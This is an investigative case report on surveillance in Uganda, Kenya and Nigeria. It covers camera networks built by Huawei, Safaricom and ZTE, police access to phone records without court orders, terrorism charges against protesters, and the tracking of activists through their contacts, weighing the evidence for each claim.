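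Police statements have since confirmed that the contract was real and included facial recognition. The allegation about the WhatsApp group still rests on the Journal's witnesses. Some of them worked inside the security services and had little to gain by inventing it, so it carries more weight than an opposition party's accusation would. Later accounts by campaign groups and other news outlets mostly cite the Journal, so they are not separate confirmation. According to DW, the Canadian research group Citizen Lab has found traces of the Pegasus spyware in both countries. This makes it more plausible that someone in each country was hacking phones, but it is not evidence about Huawei's role.

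The Ugandan episode at the centre of the investigation involved phone messages and did not require the cameras. The investigation is often cited as proof that Uganda's cameras were used against the opposition, but it is better evidence of the risk of having a vendor's engineers work alongside the security services.

### November 2020: three claims

On 18 November 2020, two months before the election, police arrested Wine as he prepared to hold a rally in eastern Uganda. They accused him of breaking Covid-19 rules, an accusation that Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda's Lethal Clampdown* (2021) calls a pretext for a clampdown on the opposition. Protests broke out in Kampala and other towns, and security forces responded with live fire. Fifty-four people died. In the following days, police began to trace people who had taken part in the protests.

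The claim that the police used cameras is the best supported, because the police made it themselves. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* reports that a team arrested 40 men after going through CCTV footage, including one filmed attacking a police commander with a hammer. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) says the police were also looking for people who burned tyres in the road, looted shops, or undressed women wearing yellow, the ruling party's colour. Some of the footage came from privately owned cameras, so even this evidence does not show how much Huawei's network contributed.

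The police used facial recognition. The main evidence is a briefing by the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, reported in New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*. He said that 836 suspects were in custody or had been arrested, and that detectives were using CCTV, "licence plate readers and facial recognition". His statement is an official admission, but he did not say how many searches detectives ran or how many arrests came from a match.

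There is reason to suspect that the number was small. When Obiga Kania described the cameras to Parliament in 2019, he listed fixed cameras, rotating cameras and number plate readers, but did not mention facial recognition. In the hammer case, the published account identifies the suspects by a red jumper and a green T-shirt, which a detective could follow from one camera to the next without any software. Police also have a motive to exaggerate what their technology can do, since people who believe that cameras can recognise their faces may stay at home.

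The claim grew as others repeated it, and only the first of these three versions fits what Enanga said. The AI Incident Database's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), which reproduces an article from Quartz Africa, says that the cameras helped to find some of the more than 836 people arrested. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*, which summarizes the same article, says that the police used the images to track down all of them. The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) then reported more than 1,000 arrests made with Huawei's facial recognition. It also quoted an unnamed Huawei official, who said that the company's work had stopped at installation.

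The claim that the police arrested people for politics and not for violence is the hardest to settle, partly because officials have given conflicting figures. Daily Monitor's *Govt probe report on November riots leaks* includes Museveni's figures, from a televised address on 29 November, and those from a confidential police report of 5 December. PEN America's *Free Expression Information Center* gives the interior minister's later count.

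| Official count of the November 2020 protests | Arrested | Charged | Remanded in custody | Cleared and freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police spokesman, days afterwards | 836 | 362 | 330 | not given |
| President Museveni, 29 November | 1,014 | 843 | 699 | 21 |
| Police report, 5 December | 1,035 (sum of its categories) | 901 | 734 | 21 |
| Interior minister, 2021 | 269 | not given | not given | not given |

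The minister also gave the figure 1,035, but for the number of people arrested over the whole election period. One of the two descriptions must be wrong, unless the match is a coincidence.

Some of those arrested had certainly been violent. Witnesses and cameras recorded assaults and looting, and protesters injured 11 police officers in the Kampala area. But the Independent, reporting when the total stood at 577, listed the allegations as robbery and taking part in unlawful protests, and the second offence does not require violence. Museveni's total also includes Wine and another opposition candidate, Patrick Amuriat, who were both arrested before the riots. Theirs are the clearest political arrests in the figures, but the police did not need cameras to find them.

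Officials' use of the word "rioter" is also suspect. Museveni said that 32 of the 54 dead were rioters. Six days later, a police report by the head of criminal investigations counted 11 and attributed 42 deaths to stray bullets. If the president could be wrong by a factor of three about the dead, his use of the word for the living is not reliable either. DFRLab's *Pro-government accounts use old images to depict Ugandan protesters as hooligans* (2020) found Twitter accounts passing off photographs of earlier unrest, some from 2011, as evidence of violence by Wine's supporters.

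A researcher would need each person's charge sheet and a record of how the police found them to settle the question. A court could order the disclosure of both. Without these records, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the police used cameras to find people after a protest against an opposition leader's arrest, and that some of those people had committed violent offences.

It is more revealing that detectives traced stone-throwers within days but apparently did not search the footage for gunmen. Twenty-nine of the dead were shot in Kampala, the part of the country with the most cameras, and Daily Monitor's reporters attributed at least three fatal shots to men in plain clothes. When journalists asked Enanga whether any officer who had shot at unarmed civilians was under arrest, he would not answer, and a year later Human Rights Watch was still calling for accountability. Cameras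 do not cover every street, and protesters had broken some of them, but a force that wanted to identify everyone who committed violence in November 2020 would still have searched the footage for gunmen.

This selectiveness had a precedent. In 2017, the Daily Monitor's *Why Museveni's cameras cannot solve rising crime* reported that several non-governmental organisations had given police CCTV footage of break-ins at their offices, but that nobody had ever been arrested.

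Families also report disappearances. Daily Monitor's *3 years on, still no closure for Nov protests victims’ families* dates 19 disappearances to the period after the protests. Nothing published connects any of them to surveillance cameras.

### Where the purpose moved

Of the six points at which a system's purpose can change, the legal definition of a terrorist is the best documented in Uganda. The government bought the cameras to catch murderers and turned to counterterrorism later, when it was looking for protesters. Kampala Post, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the security agencies had deployed under their Joint Anti-Terrorism Task Force to identify the ringleaders. People accused of burning down a magistrate's court faced terrorism charges, and Museveni later described rioters as terrorists. Burning a court might meet a reasonable definition of terrorism, but the task force's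 reported targets went well beyond the people accused of doing so.

When Museveni opened the command centre, the police chief told him that the force planned to connect its cameras and forensic system to data held by the tax authority, the national identity register and the immigration office, according to Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*. It is not clear whether the police had made any of these links by November 2020.

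Many people had access to the footage from the start. The Kampala area alone had 83 monitoring centres, with 522 operators and 50 commanders. Privacy International also mentions reports of officers selling personal data from the cameras to criminals, which would be a change of purpose without a political motive. The joint operations after the protests suggest that police shared footage with other agencies, though no document shows what they handed over. The government has published so little about watch lists and how long police keep footage that there is no evidence either way. Rights groups quoted by Quartz Africa allege that police have used the cameras to monitor opposition rallies since 2019 and that they keep data indiscriminately.

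### Number plates and trackers

In his 2018 speech, Museveni proposed tracking vehicles with electronic number plates that would emit a signal, and he joked that nobody was interested in men visiting their girlfriends. He said the law could forbid anyone to retrieve the data unless the vehicle had been at a crime scene. But police learn which vehicles were at a scene by searching the records of every vehicle nearby. Such a rule would also give little protection to someone who rode a motorcycle to a demonstration, because police treated the streets as one large crime scene in November 2020.

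The idea returned after another attack in June 2021, when gunmen tried to kill the transport minister, General Katumba Wamala, and killed his daughter and driver. Museveni ordered digital trackers for all vehicles and motorcycles. Within weeks, news emerged that the security ministry had signed a ten-year contract with a Russian company without following the procurement procedure that Ugandan law requires. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *A GPS Tracker on Every “Boda Boda”*, an essay by Dorothy Mukasa of Unwanted Witness, adds that the company was facing bankruptcy proceedings and that vehicle owners would pay it about $6 a year. The minister who had endorsed the deal said he was only carrying out a presidential directive.

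A tracker records everywhere a vehicle goes, while a number-plate camera records it only as it passes, and a driver who knows where the cameras are can avoid them. In Kampala, trackers would cover the motorcycle taxis, or boda bodas, which people of every class use and opposition supporters often ride in processions.

The government began issuing digital plates to official vehicles in November 2023 and later extended them to private ones. In mid-2025 it tried automatic fines for traffic offences caught on camera, but suspended them after an outcry from drivers. The 2018 loan request had listed traffic management among its purposes, so Parliament had been told about this use.

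Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026, in an election held during a nationwide internet shutdown. It is not established whether the police used cameras, number plates or trackers to find opposition supporters around the vote. Wine rejected the result, went into hiding and kept posting videos while the security forces looked for him. Street cameras are of little use for finding a man who stays indoors with people he trusts, but his supporters still had to travel to work and were much more exposed.

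## Case report on Kenya

On 21 September 2013, gunmen from al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group allied with al-Qaeda, attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi and killed 67 people. Less than eight months later, the interior ministry chose Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, to build a police network of street cameras, radios and command centres. Members of parliament cited Westgate when they recommended the purchase. The attack partly explains it, but the police had been trying to buy a new network since 2002.

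### An old project with a new argument

This history comes from the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014), which records an inquiry into the contract. The police were using radios about thirty years old. Tetra Radio won a licence to replace them in 2002 but never paid the fee, and a long lawsuit followed. In 2012 the government invited only Chinese firms to bid because China was to finance the project. ZTE won, and Huawei lost an appeal in January 2013, eight months before the Westgate attack. The head of the public service then cancelled the award after questions about the price. The cancelled project already combined surveillance with communications and had almost the same name as the one Safaricom later built.

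Westgate mattered more to how the ministry bought the system. In an emergency, Kenyan law let the ministry approach a single supplier only if other methods were impractical and the urgency was neither foreseeable nor caused by the ministry's own delay. The police asked for permission to skip competitive bidding on 24 March 2014 and received it the next day. The ministry awarded the contract on 8 May. The Assembly's security committee learned of the award from the news and made the ministry hold off signing while the committee investigated.

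The committee decided that the ministry had met the legal test, citing Westgate, attacks around the coastal town of Mpeketoni, the separatist Mombasa Republican Council, and threats from al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab. Its reasoning is unconvincing, since the police had been looking for new radios for twelve years. The Mpeketoni attacks can't have influenced the award, because they came after it, in June. The ministry had also given reasons unrelated to terrorism, such as robberies, kidnappings and the damage to tourism. Westgate therefore explains the speed of the purchase and the lack of competition much better than it explains why the police wanted cameras.

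Safaricom told the committee that it would install 1,800 high-definition cameras, 1,500 of them in Nairobi and 300 in Mombasa, along with three operations centres and 7,000 police devices. The price was 14.9 billion shillings before tax (about $166 million at the exchange rate the Treasury used) and 18.8 billion with tax. The state would pay 6.75 billion of this in radio spectrum, which Safaricom wanted for its own 4G service, and the rest in instalments starting a year after launch. Huawei would supply the equipment as a subcontractor because, according to Safaricom, no other supplier could deliver within four months. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, pointed out that evaluators had disqualified Huawei from the earlier competition for lack of capacity.

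The committee asked many questions about hacking, hidden costs and Safaricom's competence, but few about how the police might use the footage. Its consultants warned that people would see the system as infringing their privacy and that Kenya had no legal framework for using the recordings as evidence. The committee's minutes call the loss of privacy a "necessary evil". The committee recommended that the House approve the contract and that the government extend the system to the rest of the country.

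The committee's chairman went further and recommended connecting the system to a biometric database of citizens. Members had heard that it had no link to the central registration bureau, which could help police identify suspects. According to Business Daily, the majority leader then proposed amending the report to reserve 30 to 40% of the contract's value for local firms.

The government later fell behind on its payments to Safaricom. Money in Africa, citing parliamentary records, reports that Safaricom threatened to disconnect the system and that the Treasury then released 1.5 billion shillings to pay the company. A safe city vendor can thus have the practical power to shut down a police network. There is no sign that Safaricom has ever threatened to do so over how the police use the cameras.

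### What the agencies may intercept

In December 2014, after al-Shabaab had killed 64 people in two attacks near the north-eastern town of Mandera, Parliament passed the Security Laws (Amendment) Act, which added section 36A to the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2012. The 2012 act already allowed a senior police officer to ask the High Court for an interception order. Section 36A gives a broader power to Kenya's "national security organs" (the armed forces, the National Intelligence Service and the police). They may intercept communications to detect, deter and disrupt terrorism, under procedures that a minister writes and the National Assembly approves. The section limits the constitutional right to privacy for this purpose, as long as the interception is directly relevant to terrorism. The section itself does not mention a judge. The High Court struck out other parts of the 2014 act but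 let section 36A stand.

The power depends on what counts as terrorism. Under the 2012 act, a terrorist act must involve a serious harm, such as violence, danger to life, major damage to property or disruption of essential services, and have an aim such as frightening the public, coercing the government or destabilising the country's institutions. A protest or strike that disrupts services is exempt if nobody intends violence, danger to the public or serious damage. A march that blocks a road is therefore not terrorism, but arson during a march might be if prosecutors can prove one of these aims.

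Section 36A of the Prevention of Terrorism Act covers communications, so it does not limit what the police do with street cameras, but it is important for phones. In a 2025 letter to Amnesty International, Safaricom's lawyers listed the Act among the laws under which the company may share customer data.

### Finding protesters: cameras

In June 2024, young Kenyans began protesting against a finance bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. On 25 June some of them entered parliament, and police fired on the crowds. Large protests returned in June and July 2025. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) estimates that security agencies were responsible for at least 3,000 arbitrary arrests, 83 enforced disappearances and 128 killings after June 2024. Human Rights Watch found that the officers behind the disappearances came from several services, including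 the Anti-Terrorism Police Unit. At least one counterterrorism unit was therefore working against protesters, whatever technology it used to find them.

Amnesty is also the main source for the claim that police used cameras. It says that facial recognition cameras from the 2014 project densely cover Nairobi's central business district, where major protests take place. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, also says that the network's almost 2,000 cameras have facial recognition capacity. Both claims describe what the equipment can do. In its chapter on surveillance, Amnesty does not name any protester whom police identified by camera. Safaricom told Amnesty that it had installed CCTV cameras to send real-time footage to a command centre. The equipment list the company gave Parliament in 2014 does not include facial recognition, though the police could have added the software later.

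The government's plan for a new system is the best clue to the old one's limits. In June 2026 the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced a facial recognition system costing 25 billion shillings, roughly $190 million. Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026) reports that procurement was almost complete and that he expected to deploy the system within three to six months. *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First* (Kamau, 2026) adds that it will cover six cities and use the National Registration Bureau's database.

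The committee's chairman had wanted much the same link in 2014. The minister presented the link as new, so in 2024 and 2025 police probably couldn't search the national register for a face seen on a Nairobi street. They might have matched faces against smaller collections, such as photographs of people they had arrested.

The new system's declared purpose already includes protests, so using it there will not require expanding its mandate. "Goons" is the Kenyan term for gangs who attack people and property at demonstrations. They are a real problem, but the police will decide who counts as a goon. Monitors from a coalition of Kenyan rights groups watched armed gangs attack marchers in June 2025 and reported that police at times accompanied, supported and directed the gangs.

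The government has admitted using people to watch crowds. After the largely peaceful anniversary marches of 25 June 2026, Murkomen said that undercover detectives had been among the demonstrators and defended this as a way of keeping order, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Murkomen Defends Plain-Clothes Officers* (2026). A detective in the crowd can film faces at close range and overhear names, so some identifications that protesters attribute to cameras may have come from these officers.

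### Finding protesters: phone records

The evidence about phones is much stronger, though most of it comes from cases outside the protests. Every call or text creates a call data record, which shows the numbers involved, the time and the mast that carried it. Kenyan police need a court order to obtain these records. In October 2024 the Nation, a Kenyan daily, reported that security agencies had had "virtually unfettered access" to them for years. Police officers and civilian employees of Safaricom told its reporters that police could get the records without a formal process. Requests went through a team of police officers attached to the company's headquarters.

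The reporters also traced the system's origins. Safaricom already used fraud-detection software from Neural Technologies, a British company, and every call record passed through it. In 2012 Safaricom asked Neural Technologies to connect this system to the police, and a tool for catching fraudsters became a search tool for detectives. Jeff Cheatham, then a project manager at Neural Technologies, described the idea to the reporters on the record.

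The cases the Nation documented took place before the protests. In one, Trevor Ndwiga, who was on bond for terrorism-related offences, disappeared in September 2021. Safaricom certified two sets of records for his phone over the same period, one placing him on the way to the Somali border and the other in Nairobi. The discrepancy is serious evidence about the handling of phone records, but it does not show how anyone found a protester in 2024. The reporters wrote only that their findings raised concerns about the later abductions. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026) returns to the subject, but it is not independent confirmation because Shabibi worked on the Nation's investigation.

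The police did not answer the Nation's questions. Safaricom did, and it also issued a public statement on 31 October 2024. *Safaricom Reaffirms Data Privacy Commitment Amid Growing Concerns* (Ranjan, 2024) quotes the statement's main points, which are that the company shares customer data only when a court order requires it, and that call records do not show anyone's live location because they are created for billing after a call ends.

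Although a call record is made at the end of a call, it still shows which mast the phone was using, so someone with quick access to the records can follow a person from call to call. They may also be able to ring the phone to produce a new record. Bernard Kavuli, a 24-year-old student, swore in an affidavit that he received suspicious calls on 22 December 2024, and that men forced him into a car that evening and held him for more than two weeks. Amnesty suggests that his captors may have called him to generate location data. This is plausible, but Kavuli could not have known the purpose of the calls.

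Evidence in court contradicted the first point. On 14 November 2024, two weeks after Safaricom's statement, detectives asked the company for the records of four numbers linked to David Mokaya, a university student they accused of posting an image of a coffin bearing President William Ruto's photograph. According to News Trends' *Safaricom Admits to Releasing Student’s Data Without Court Order, Court Hears*, Safaricom handed over a month of records without a court order, including a call traced to a part of the town of Eldoret through the handset's serial number. The witness was Daniel Khamisi of Safaricom's security department, whom Amnesty describes as a police officer stationed at the company. The descriptions may differ because Safaricom and the police work so closely together.

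In February 2026 the magistrate acquitted Mokaya and said the police had failed in their duty by obtaining evidence from Safaricom without court orders, the Nation reported. The High Court has since temporarily barred detectives from sharing his data. Mokaya's case concerned a post rather than a march, but ordinary detectives investigating an alleged insult to the president got the records without having to invoke terrorism.

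Safaricom has also become less definite about its rules. In its 2024 statement, it said it allowed access only with a court order. In its 2025 letter to Amnesty, it said it permits access with "appropriate legal instruments" or in other circumstances defined by law. The lawyers declined to discuss the testimony in Mokaya's case because it was still before the court, and did not say whether Safaricom had investigated. The National Intelligence Service told Amnesty that it knew of the allegations and would advise the relevant authorities on its findings. Safaricom's position is awkward because it built the police cameras and holds the phone records of almost two-thirds of mobile subscribers, while the government owns about a third of its shares.

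### Finding protesters: social media

Activists also say that the state monitors social media to choose its targets. Kavuli's captors questioned him repeatedly about his posts on X, and several of the young people who disappeared in December 2024 had shared satirical images of the president. These accounts are good evidence that someone was reading the posts, but not that the state used special software, since anyone with an account can read a public post. One notorious case began when the deputy inspector general of police complained about online posts. Officers arrested the blogger Albert Ojwang, who died in custody in June 2025.

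The most detailed allegation about software comes from Mary Wachuka Maina, a Canadian-Kenyan developer who is suing four men close to President Ruto. She says they hired her in late 2023 to build a system that would monitor opposition figures, critics and journalists and run a network of fake accounts. The men deny it. She also says the deal collapsed because nobody paid her. Even if she is right, her case is evidence only of what people around the president wanted, and it doesn't show that the security agencies used such a system. In a separate case, Citizen Lab found commercial spyware on the phones of two filmmakers after police had held them.

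In BBC News' *Amnesty: Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters* (2025), the interior minister responded to Amnesty's allegation that the state paid people to threaten activists online by saying that the government "does not sanction harassment or violence against any citizen". The reply does not address whether officials monitored what the activists wrote.

### Protesters as terrorism suspects

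During the protests of 25 June and 7 July 2025, some people attacked police stations, courts and government offices. Prosecutors responded with charges under the Prevention of Terrorism Act. The Standard's *Shade of terror* gives the interior ministry's figure of 71 people charged under terrorism provisions by late July. Amnesty counted more than 100 protesters charged by that month. A coalition of 37 rights groups, quoted by Rainbow Radio (2025), said the state had detained "hundreds" on fabricated terrorism charges. The coalition was counting detentions, which may explain part of the gap. Even the ministry's figure is large for a law that Parliament wrote with al-Shabaab in mind.

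Prosecutors brought 37 of the suspects before the Kahawa court in Nairobi together, including 25 from the town of Kikuyu and ten from Matuu. Detectives named two of the accused as the ringleaders. According to Omondi (2025), in *ODPP defends terrorism charges targeting protesters, activists*, the prosecutors reasoned that the attacks were planned and coordinated rather than spontaneous.

To prove terrorism, however, prosecutors have to show an aim such as intimidating the public or compelling the government, and planning alone is not enough. A gang that planned to burn and loot an office for money would be committing a serious crime, but not terrorism. Eric Theuri, a former president of the Law Society of Kenya, argues that other criminal laws already cover killings and destruction of property. Faith Odhiambo, who also led the society, accepts terrorism charges against protesters only where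 there is clear evidence of terrorist intent.

Police arrested Boniface Mwangi, a well-known anti-corruption activist, on 19 July 2025. The next day, according to FIDH's *Kenya: Escalating judicial harassment of Boniface Mwangi*, detectives announced that he faced terrorism and money-laundering charges over his role in organising the June protest. On 21 July prosecutors charged him only with unlawful possession of ammunition, and the court freed him on bond. Lin and Connor (2025), in *Kenya drops terror charges against activist Boniface Mwangi*, note that the change followed widespread condemnation. The detectives probably had no evidence of terrorism, since they dropped the accusation so quickly, though they may have had some and given way to the criticism. Most of the other defendants could not count on similar public attention.

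A terrorism charge has consequences even without a conviction. David Maraga, a former chief justice, argues that reckless use of the act violates the right to bail. Investigators can also argue that section 36A lets them intercept a terrorism suspect's calls. It is not publicly known whether they used that power on any of the 2025 defendants.

### What is proved and what people infer

Court testimony and the magistrate's ruling establish that detectives obtained a critic's phone records from Safaricom without a court order. The terrorism charges are equally certain, since prosecutors have publicly defended them. The claim that agencies used phone records to find the people they abducted is an inference, but a reasonable one. Kenyans must register their SIM cards, so officers can find an activist's number from a name, and Mokaya's case shows how easily they could then get the records. Justin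 Muturi, who was attorney general in June 2024, has given an insider's account of who was responsible for one abduction. He says that the president phoned the head of the National Intelligence Service, confirmed that the agency was holding Muturi's son and ordered his release. Muturi does not explain how the agents had found his son.

There is much less evidence that police used face recognition to identify people in the crowds. Cameras stand where the marches took place, two organisations say these cameras can recognise faces, and police later found many of the marchers. But many of those who disappeared were already well known online under their own names, and officers also had informants, posts and phone records. Face recognition would have been most useful for identifying unknown marchers, and the people in the best-documented cases were not hard to identify.

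The lack of a confirmed face match is only weak evidence that police made none. Police do not publish their search logs, and someone taken off the street by men in an unmarked car never receives a charge sheet that explains how they found him. The defendants at Kahawa have a better chance of finding out, because their lawyers can ask the prosecution how detectives first identified each of them. The answer might be a witness, a phone, a video or a face match.

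## Case report on Nigeria

Nigeria has a stronger counterterrorism case for surveillance than Uganda or Kenya. Its war with Boko Haram continues, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes renewed attacks on civilians by one of the group's factions. In two raids in November 2025, kidnappers took more than 250 people, many of them children. Nigeria also has extensive records of loans, budgets, treasury payments and court orders, which make it possible to compare what officials said they were buying with what arrived and whom the agencies used it on.

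### The cameras of 2010

On 7 August 2010 the government signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a National Public Security Communication System. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer’s credit*, the bank lent 85% of the price at 2.5% interest over 20 years, and Nigeria paid the rest. The system consisted of a national phone and data network, about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos, police databases, an emergency number, and video links between police commands. Nigeria Communications Week quotes testimony to parliament that the network's 1.5 million phone lines were meant to earn revenue from subscribers.

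AidData's description of the five parts does not mention face recognition. The 11-country study puts Nigeria's spending at $470 million, the same as the price of the 2010 contract, and TRT Afrika's *Nigeria spend money wey reach $470m on AI-powered surveillance machines* (2026) describes that money as spending on face and number-plate recognition. If the study counted that contract, much of the largest total in Africa paid for a phone network and ordinary cameras. The study also lists 10,000 smart cameras, five times as many as ZTE's contract covered, so at least its camera count must draw on other projects.

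Nigerian officials signed the camera contract before Boko Haram threatened the cities where, according to Fortune (2016), the cameras were meant to improve anti-terror monitoring. News Express' *$470 million CCTV Camera Project* (2016) traces the project to President Umaru Musa Yar'Adua, who died in May 2010, and gives its purpose as curbing insecurity. When officials signed, Boko Haram had been fairly quiet since security forces crushed its 2009 uprising. It returned in September 2010 with a prison raid in the northern city of Bauchi, and by 2011 it was bombing Abuja. As in Kenya, terrorism became the best-known reason for a system that officials had already decided to buy.

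The cameras did little for either counterterrorism or domestic political control. ZTE says it finished installing them between 2011 and 2012. The Eagle Online's *How Chinese firm ZTE scammed Nigeria of $470m in security contract* alleges that the Abuja cameras were not working after the bombing of the UN building there in August 2011, although by ZTE's dates the company may still have been installing them. AidData records that the network then went unused for years because it cost too much to run. Vandals damaged it badly, and the News Agency of Nigeria reported that almost none of the camera equipment had survived theft and traffic accidents. In 2018 the government announced plans to revive the network.

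At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, ZTE's representative could not say whether the CCTV system still worked. *Reps halt payments to ZTE over $460m CCTV project* (Odekina, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to maintain it for three months, later extended to six, and that the representative blamed the government for not paying for upkeep afterwards. Unlike Mauritius, which committed to its supplier for 20 years, Nigeria let its supplier go after six months. It lost the use of the cameras but still had to repay the loan.

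The committee responded by ordering the central bank to stop paying ZTE, and a bank official said that $15.37 million was due. That sum is almost certainly owed to the lender, Eximbank. Nigeria is repaying $399.5 million over the 13 years after the loan's grace period, and 26 equal half-yearly instalments would be $15.37 million each. Withholding one would put Nigeria behind on its debt and cost ZTE nothing, because Eximbank had paid out the whole loan by the end of 2020.

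Nigerian institutions have repeatedly investigated the contract without finding out where the money went. allAfrica's *The $470 Million Abuja CCTV Scandal* reports that the current parliamentary inquiry is the third and that the earlier ones produced no report. In May 2023 a court ordered the finance ministry to name the contractors who had received money from the loan. Three years later, facing contempt proceedings, the ministry replied that there were no detailed records identifying the local contractors, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *SERAP demands disclosure of contractors in $460m Abuja CCTV project*. Nigeria's procurement chief had told parliament that any project his office did not process was illegal unless it counted as a national-security project.

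### Budgets for tracking phones

Most of the later purchases are for tracking and intercepting phones. The International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR), a Nigerian newsroom, published a series about them in 2026. Its reporters compared budgets with treasury payments, company registers and shipping records, and interviewed people the agencies had arrested. Akewushola's *Surveillance by proxy* covers the police, whose main platform, COBWEB, belongs to their Technical Intelligence Unit. The police have never published what COBWEB can do. In 2018 the head of the force said it would link all the state commands, and a police commissioner called it a tracking system.

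| Police budget | Tracking systems, including COBWEB (₦ million) | Other intelligence equipment (₦ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 257 | 38 |
| 2021 | 154 | 125 |
| 2022 | – | 1,100 |
| 2023 | 11,500 | – |
| 2024 | 2,900 | – |
| 2025 | 2,900 | – |

The 2023 figure consists of ₦7.5 billion for a Cyber Intelligence Tracking System and ₦4 billion for activating and upgrading COBWEB. Inflation, about 34% by June 2024, explains only part of the growth since 2020.

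A budget line only permits spending, so the treasury's payment data is better evidence of what the police bought. It lists ₦16.9 million paid to Ontrac Technologies in December 2021 for a COBWEB data server. In December 2023 the police paid Ontrac another ₦2.62 billion, about two-thirds of that year's COBWEB budget, as part payment for the upgrade. Akewushola reports no payment for the Cyber Intelligence Tracking System, the largest budget line, so it is unclear whether the police ever bought it.

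Ontrac's registered address was a house whose guards had never heard of the company. Ontrac nevertheless took delivery of at least 63 consignments between May and July 2024 from Signum Intelligence, a British company that sells interception technology to governments. They included antenna modules, electronic modules and cables. A security expert told Akewushola that police could use such parts to find kidnappers and their hostages, or to protect their own radio traffic. The police did not answer repeated questions about whether they had used COBWEB on journalists or activists.

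Many agencies besides the police buy surveillance technology. The Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* found that Nigeria allows far more agencies to conduct surveillance than the other countries in the study. Action Group on Free Civic Space's *The Security Playbook* found that security agencies budgeted a total of ₦104 billion for tracing and monitoring communications between 2011 and 2021. The largest shares went to the Defence Space Administration, the Office of the National Security Adviser and the Defence Intelligence Agency. Citizen Lab has linked the Defence Intelligence Agency to the phone-location company Circles.

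There is some evidence that agencies use these techniques on terrorists. In June 2022 gunmen attacked a Catholic church in the south-western town of Owo. A witness from the State Security Service, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, told a court in February 2026 how investigators traced one suspect. They took the thousands of phone numbers that had connected to masts in three places shortly before and after the attack, filtered them, and followed individual handsets by their serial numbers. Mac-Leva reports this testimony in *How DSS Spyware acquisition enables illegal wiretaps and detentions*, alongside much worse uses of surveillance.

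In one of them, in June 2021, the same agency stopped a vehicle while looking for a suspected member of the Indigenous People of Biafra. Officers took three passengers' phones and dialled numbers on them in search of a contact called "Blood". They found nothing, but two of the men spent three years in a military detention centre without trial, and the third spent five. The agency ignored a court order to charge or release the men. Its spokesperson told Mac-Leva that it has followed standard procedures since new leadership took over in 2024 and has compensated some people it wrongly held.

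### From a protest to a treason charge

On 1 August 2024 Nigerians began ten days of #EndBadGovernance protests against the rising cost of living. The National Human Rights Commission counted 1,200 people arrested and detained, and Amnesty International reported that police killed at least 24. The Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism spent six months investigating the surveillance behind the arrests, using interviews with protesters and more than a decade of government spending data. *Part I* of the resulting series (Amzat, 2026), published in October, reports very rapid growth in security spending and says that several agencies declined repeated requests for comment.

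Angel Innocent, one of the protesters Amzat interviewed, had watched aircraft film the crowds in Abuja. About a week into the protests, hooded men took her from her home, and she spent nearly two months in detention. She says the men boasted that digital technology had helped them find her, and she later learned that they had been following her movements and calls for two days. Amzat says the men belonged to the Office of the National Security Adviser, which did not respond. Her account is good evidence that they tracked her phone, but weaker evidence that they picked her out from the aerial footage, because she had no way of knowing whether they did.

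The ICIR's *How NIA tracked, framed #EndBadGovernance protesters for treason* reconstructs the case of Michael Adaramoye, an Abuja activist, for which there is a second witness and a court record. Before his arrest, a man who talked like a fellow organiser called him about the planned protests and asked to meet. Adaramoye suspected a trap and declined. Security guards at his housing estate warned the activists that strangers were asking about them.

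At about 2 a.m. on 5 August, masked men entered the building and seized Adaramoye's phone. An officer looked at it and said, "This is the target." The men were from the National Intelligence Agency, which is legally responsible for intelligence outside Nigeria. They blindfolded Adaramoye and others and drove them around for nearly an hour before taking them to the agency's premises. He says interrogators there told him who had called him in recent days and what he and the callers had discussed.

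The agency handed Adaramoye to the police, who held him until 2 September, when prosecutors charged him and nine others with treason and other offences, accusing them of trying to topple the president. According to Adaramoye, the prosecutors produced none of the communications that his interrogators had described. The court granted bail on 11 September, though he spent 34 days in prison in all. The court acquitted him and his co-defendants after 16 months.

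The caller and the strangers at the estate show that agents had chosen him as a target before the arrest, and his name was already well known among activists. The agency had his phone during the interrogation, so it could have taken his call history from the handset. The phone would not have revealed what people said in the calls unless he had recorded them. The interrogators could have learned that from an informer, from the people he had spoken to, or by intercepting his calls. Interception is plausible because parliament had approved ₦4.86 billion in 2021 for the agency to intercept WhatsApp messages and calls on Thuraya, a satellite phone network, but no document shows that the agency used either system on him.

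It is much harder to say how many of the 1,200 arrests involved surveillance, because no agency has published a breakdown. Protesters told Amzat that officers had tracked many people to their homes and places of worship, but police also arrest people in the street during protests, which takes no technology. The detailed accounts of tracking come mostly from organisers and other prominent activists, so they may be poor evidence of what happened to the hundreds of less prominent detainees.

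### Reaching activists through their contacts

In the simplest and most clearly described method, officers obtain a target's call records, identify the people he calls most often, and detain one of them until that person leads them to him. A journalist whom officers found through the caretaker of his building said they called these people "soft targets".

Officers caught Juwon Sanyaolu at a shopping centre on the evening of 11 June 2024, the day before a protest he had announced. He says they admitted tracking the number he called most, which belonged to a friend. Daniel Akande, an organiser of the August protests, says police detained four people before they reached him in church on 1 September: a former driver, the woman who had printed his leaflets, his church leader and a student who had phoned to thank him. Arinze reports in *Without warrants* that police looking for the reporter Sodeeq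 Atanda in December 2025 took his wife and their nine-month-old baby. Spaces for Change's *Victims Speak* collects further accounts from people who say agencies targeted them.

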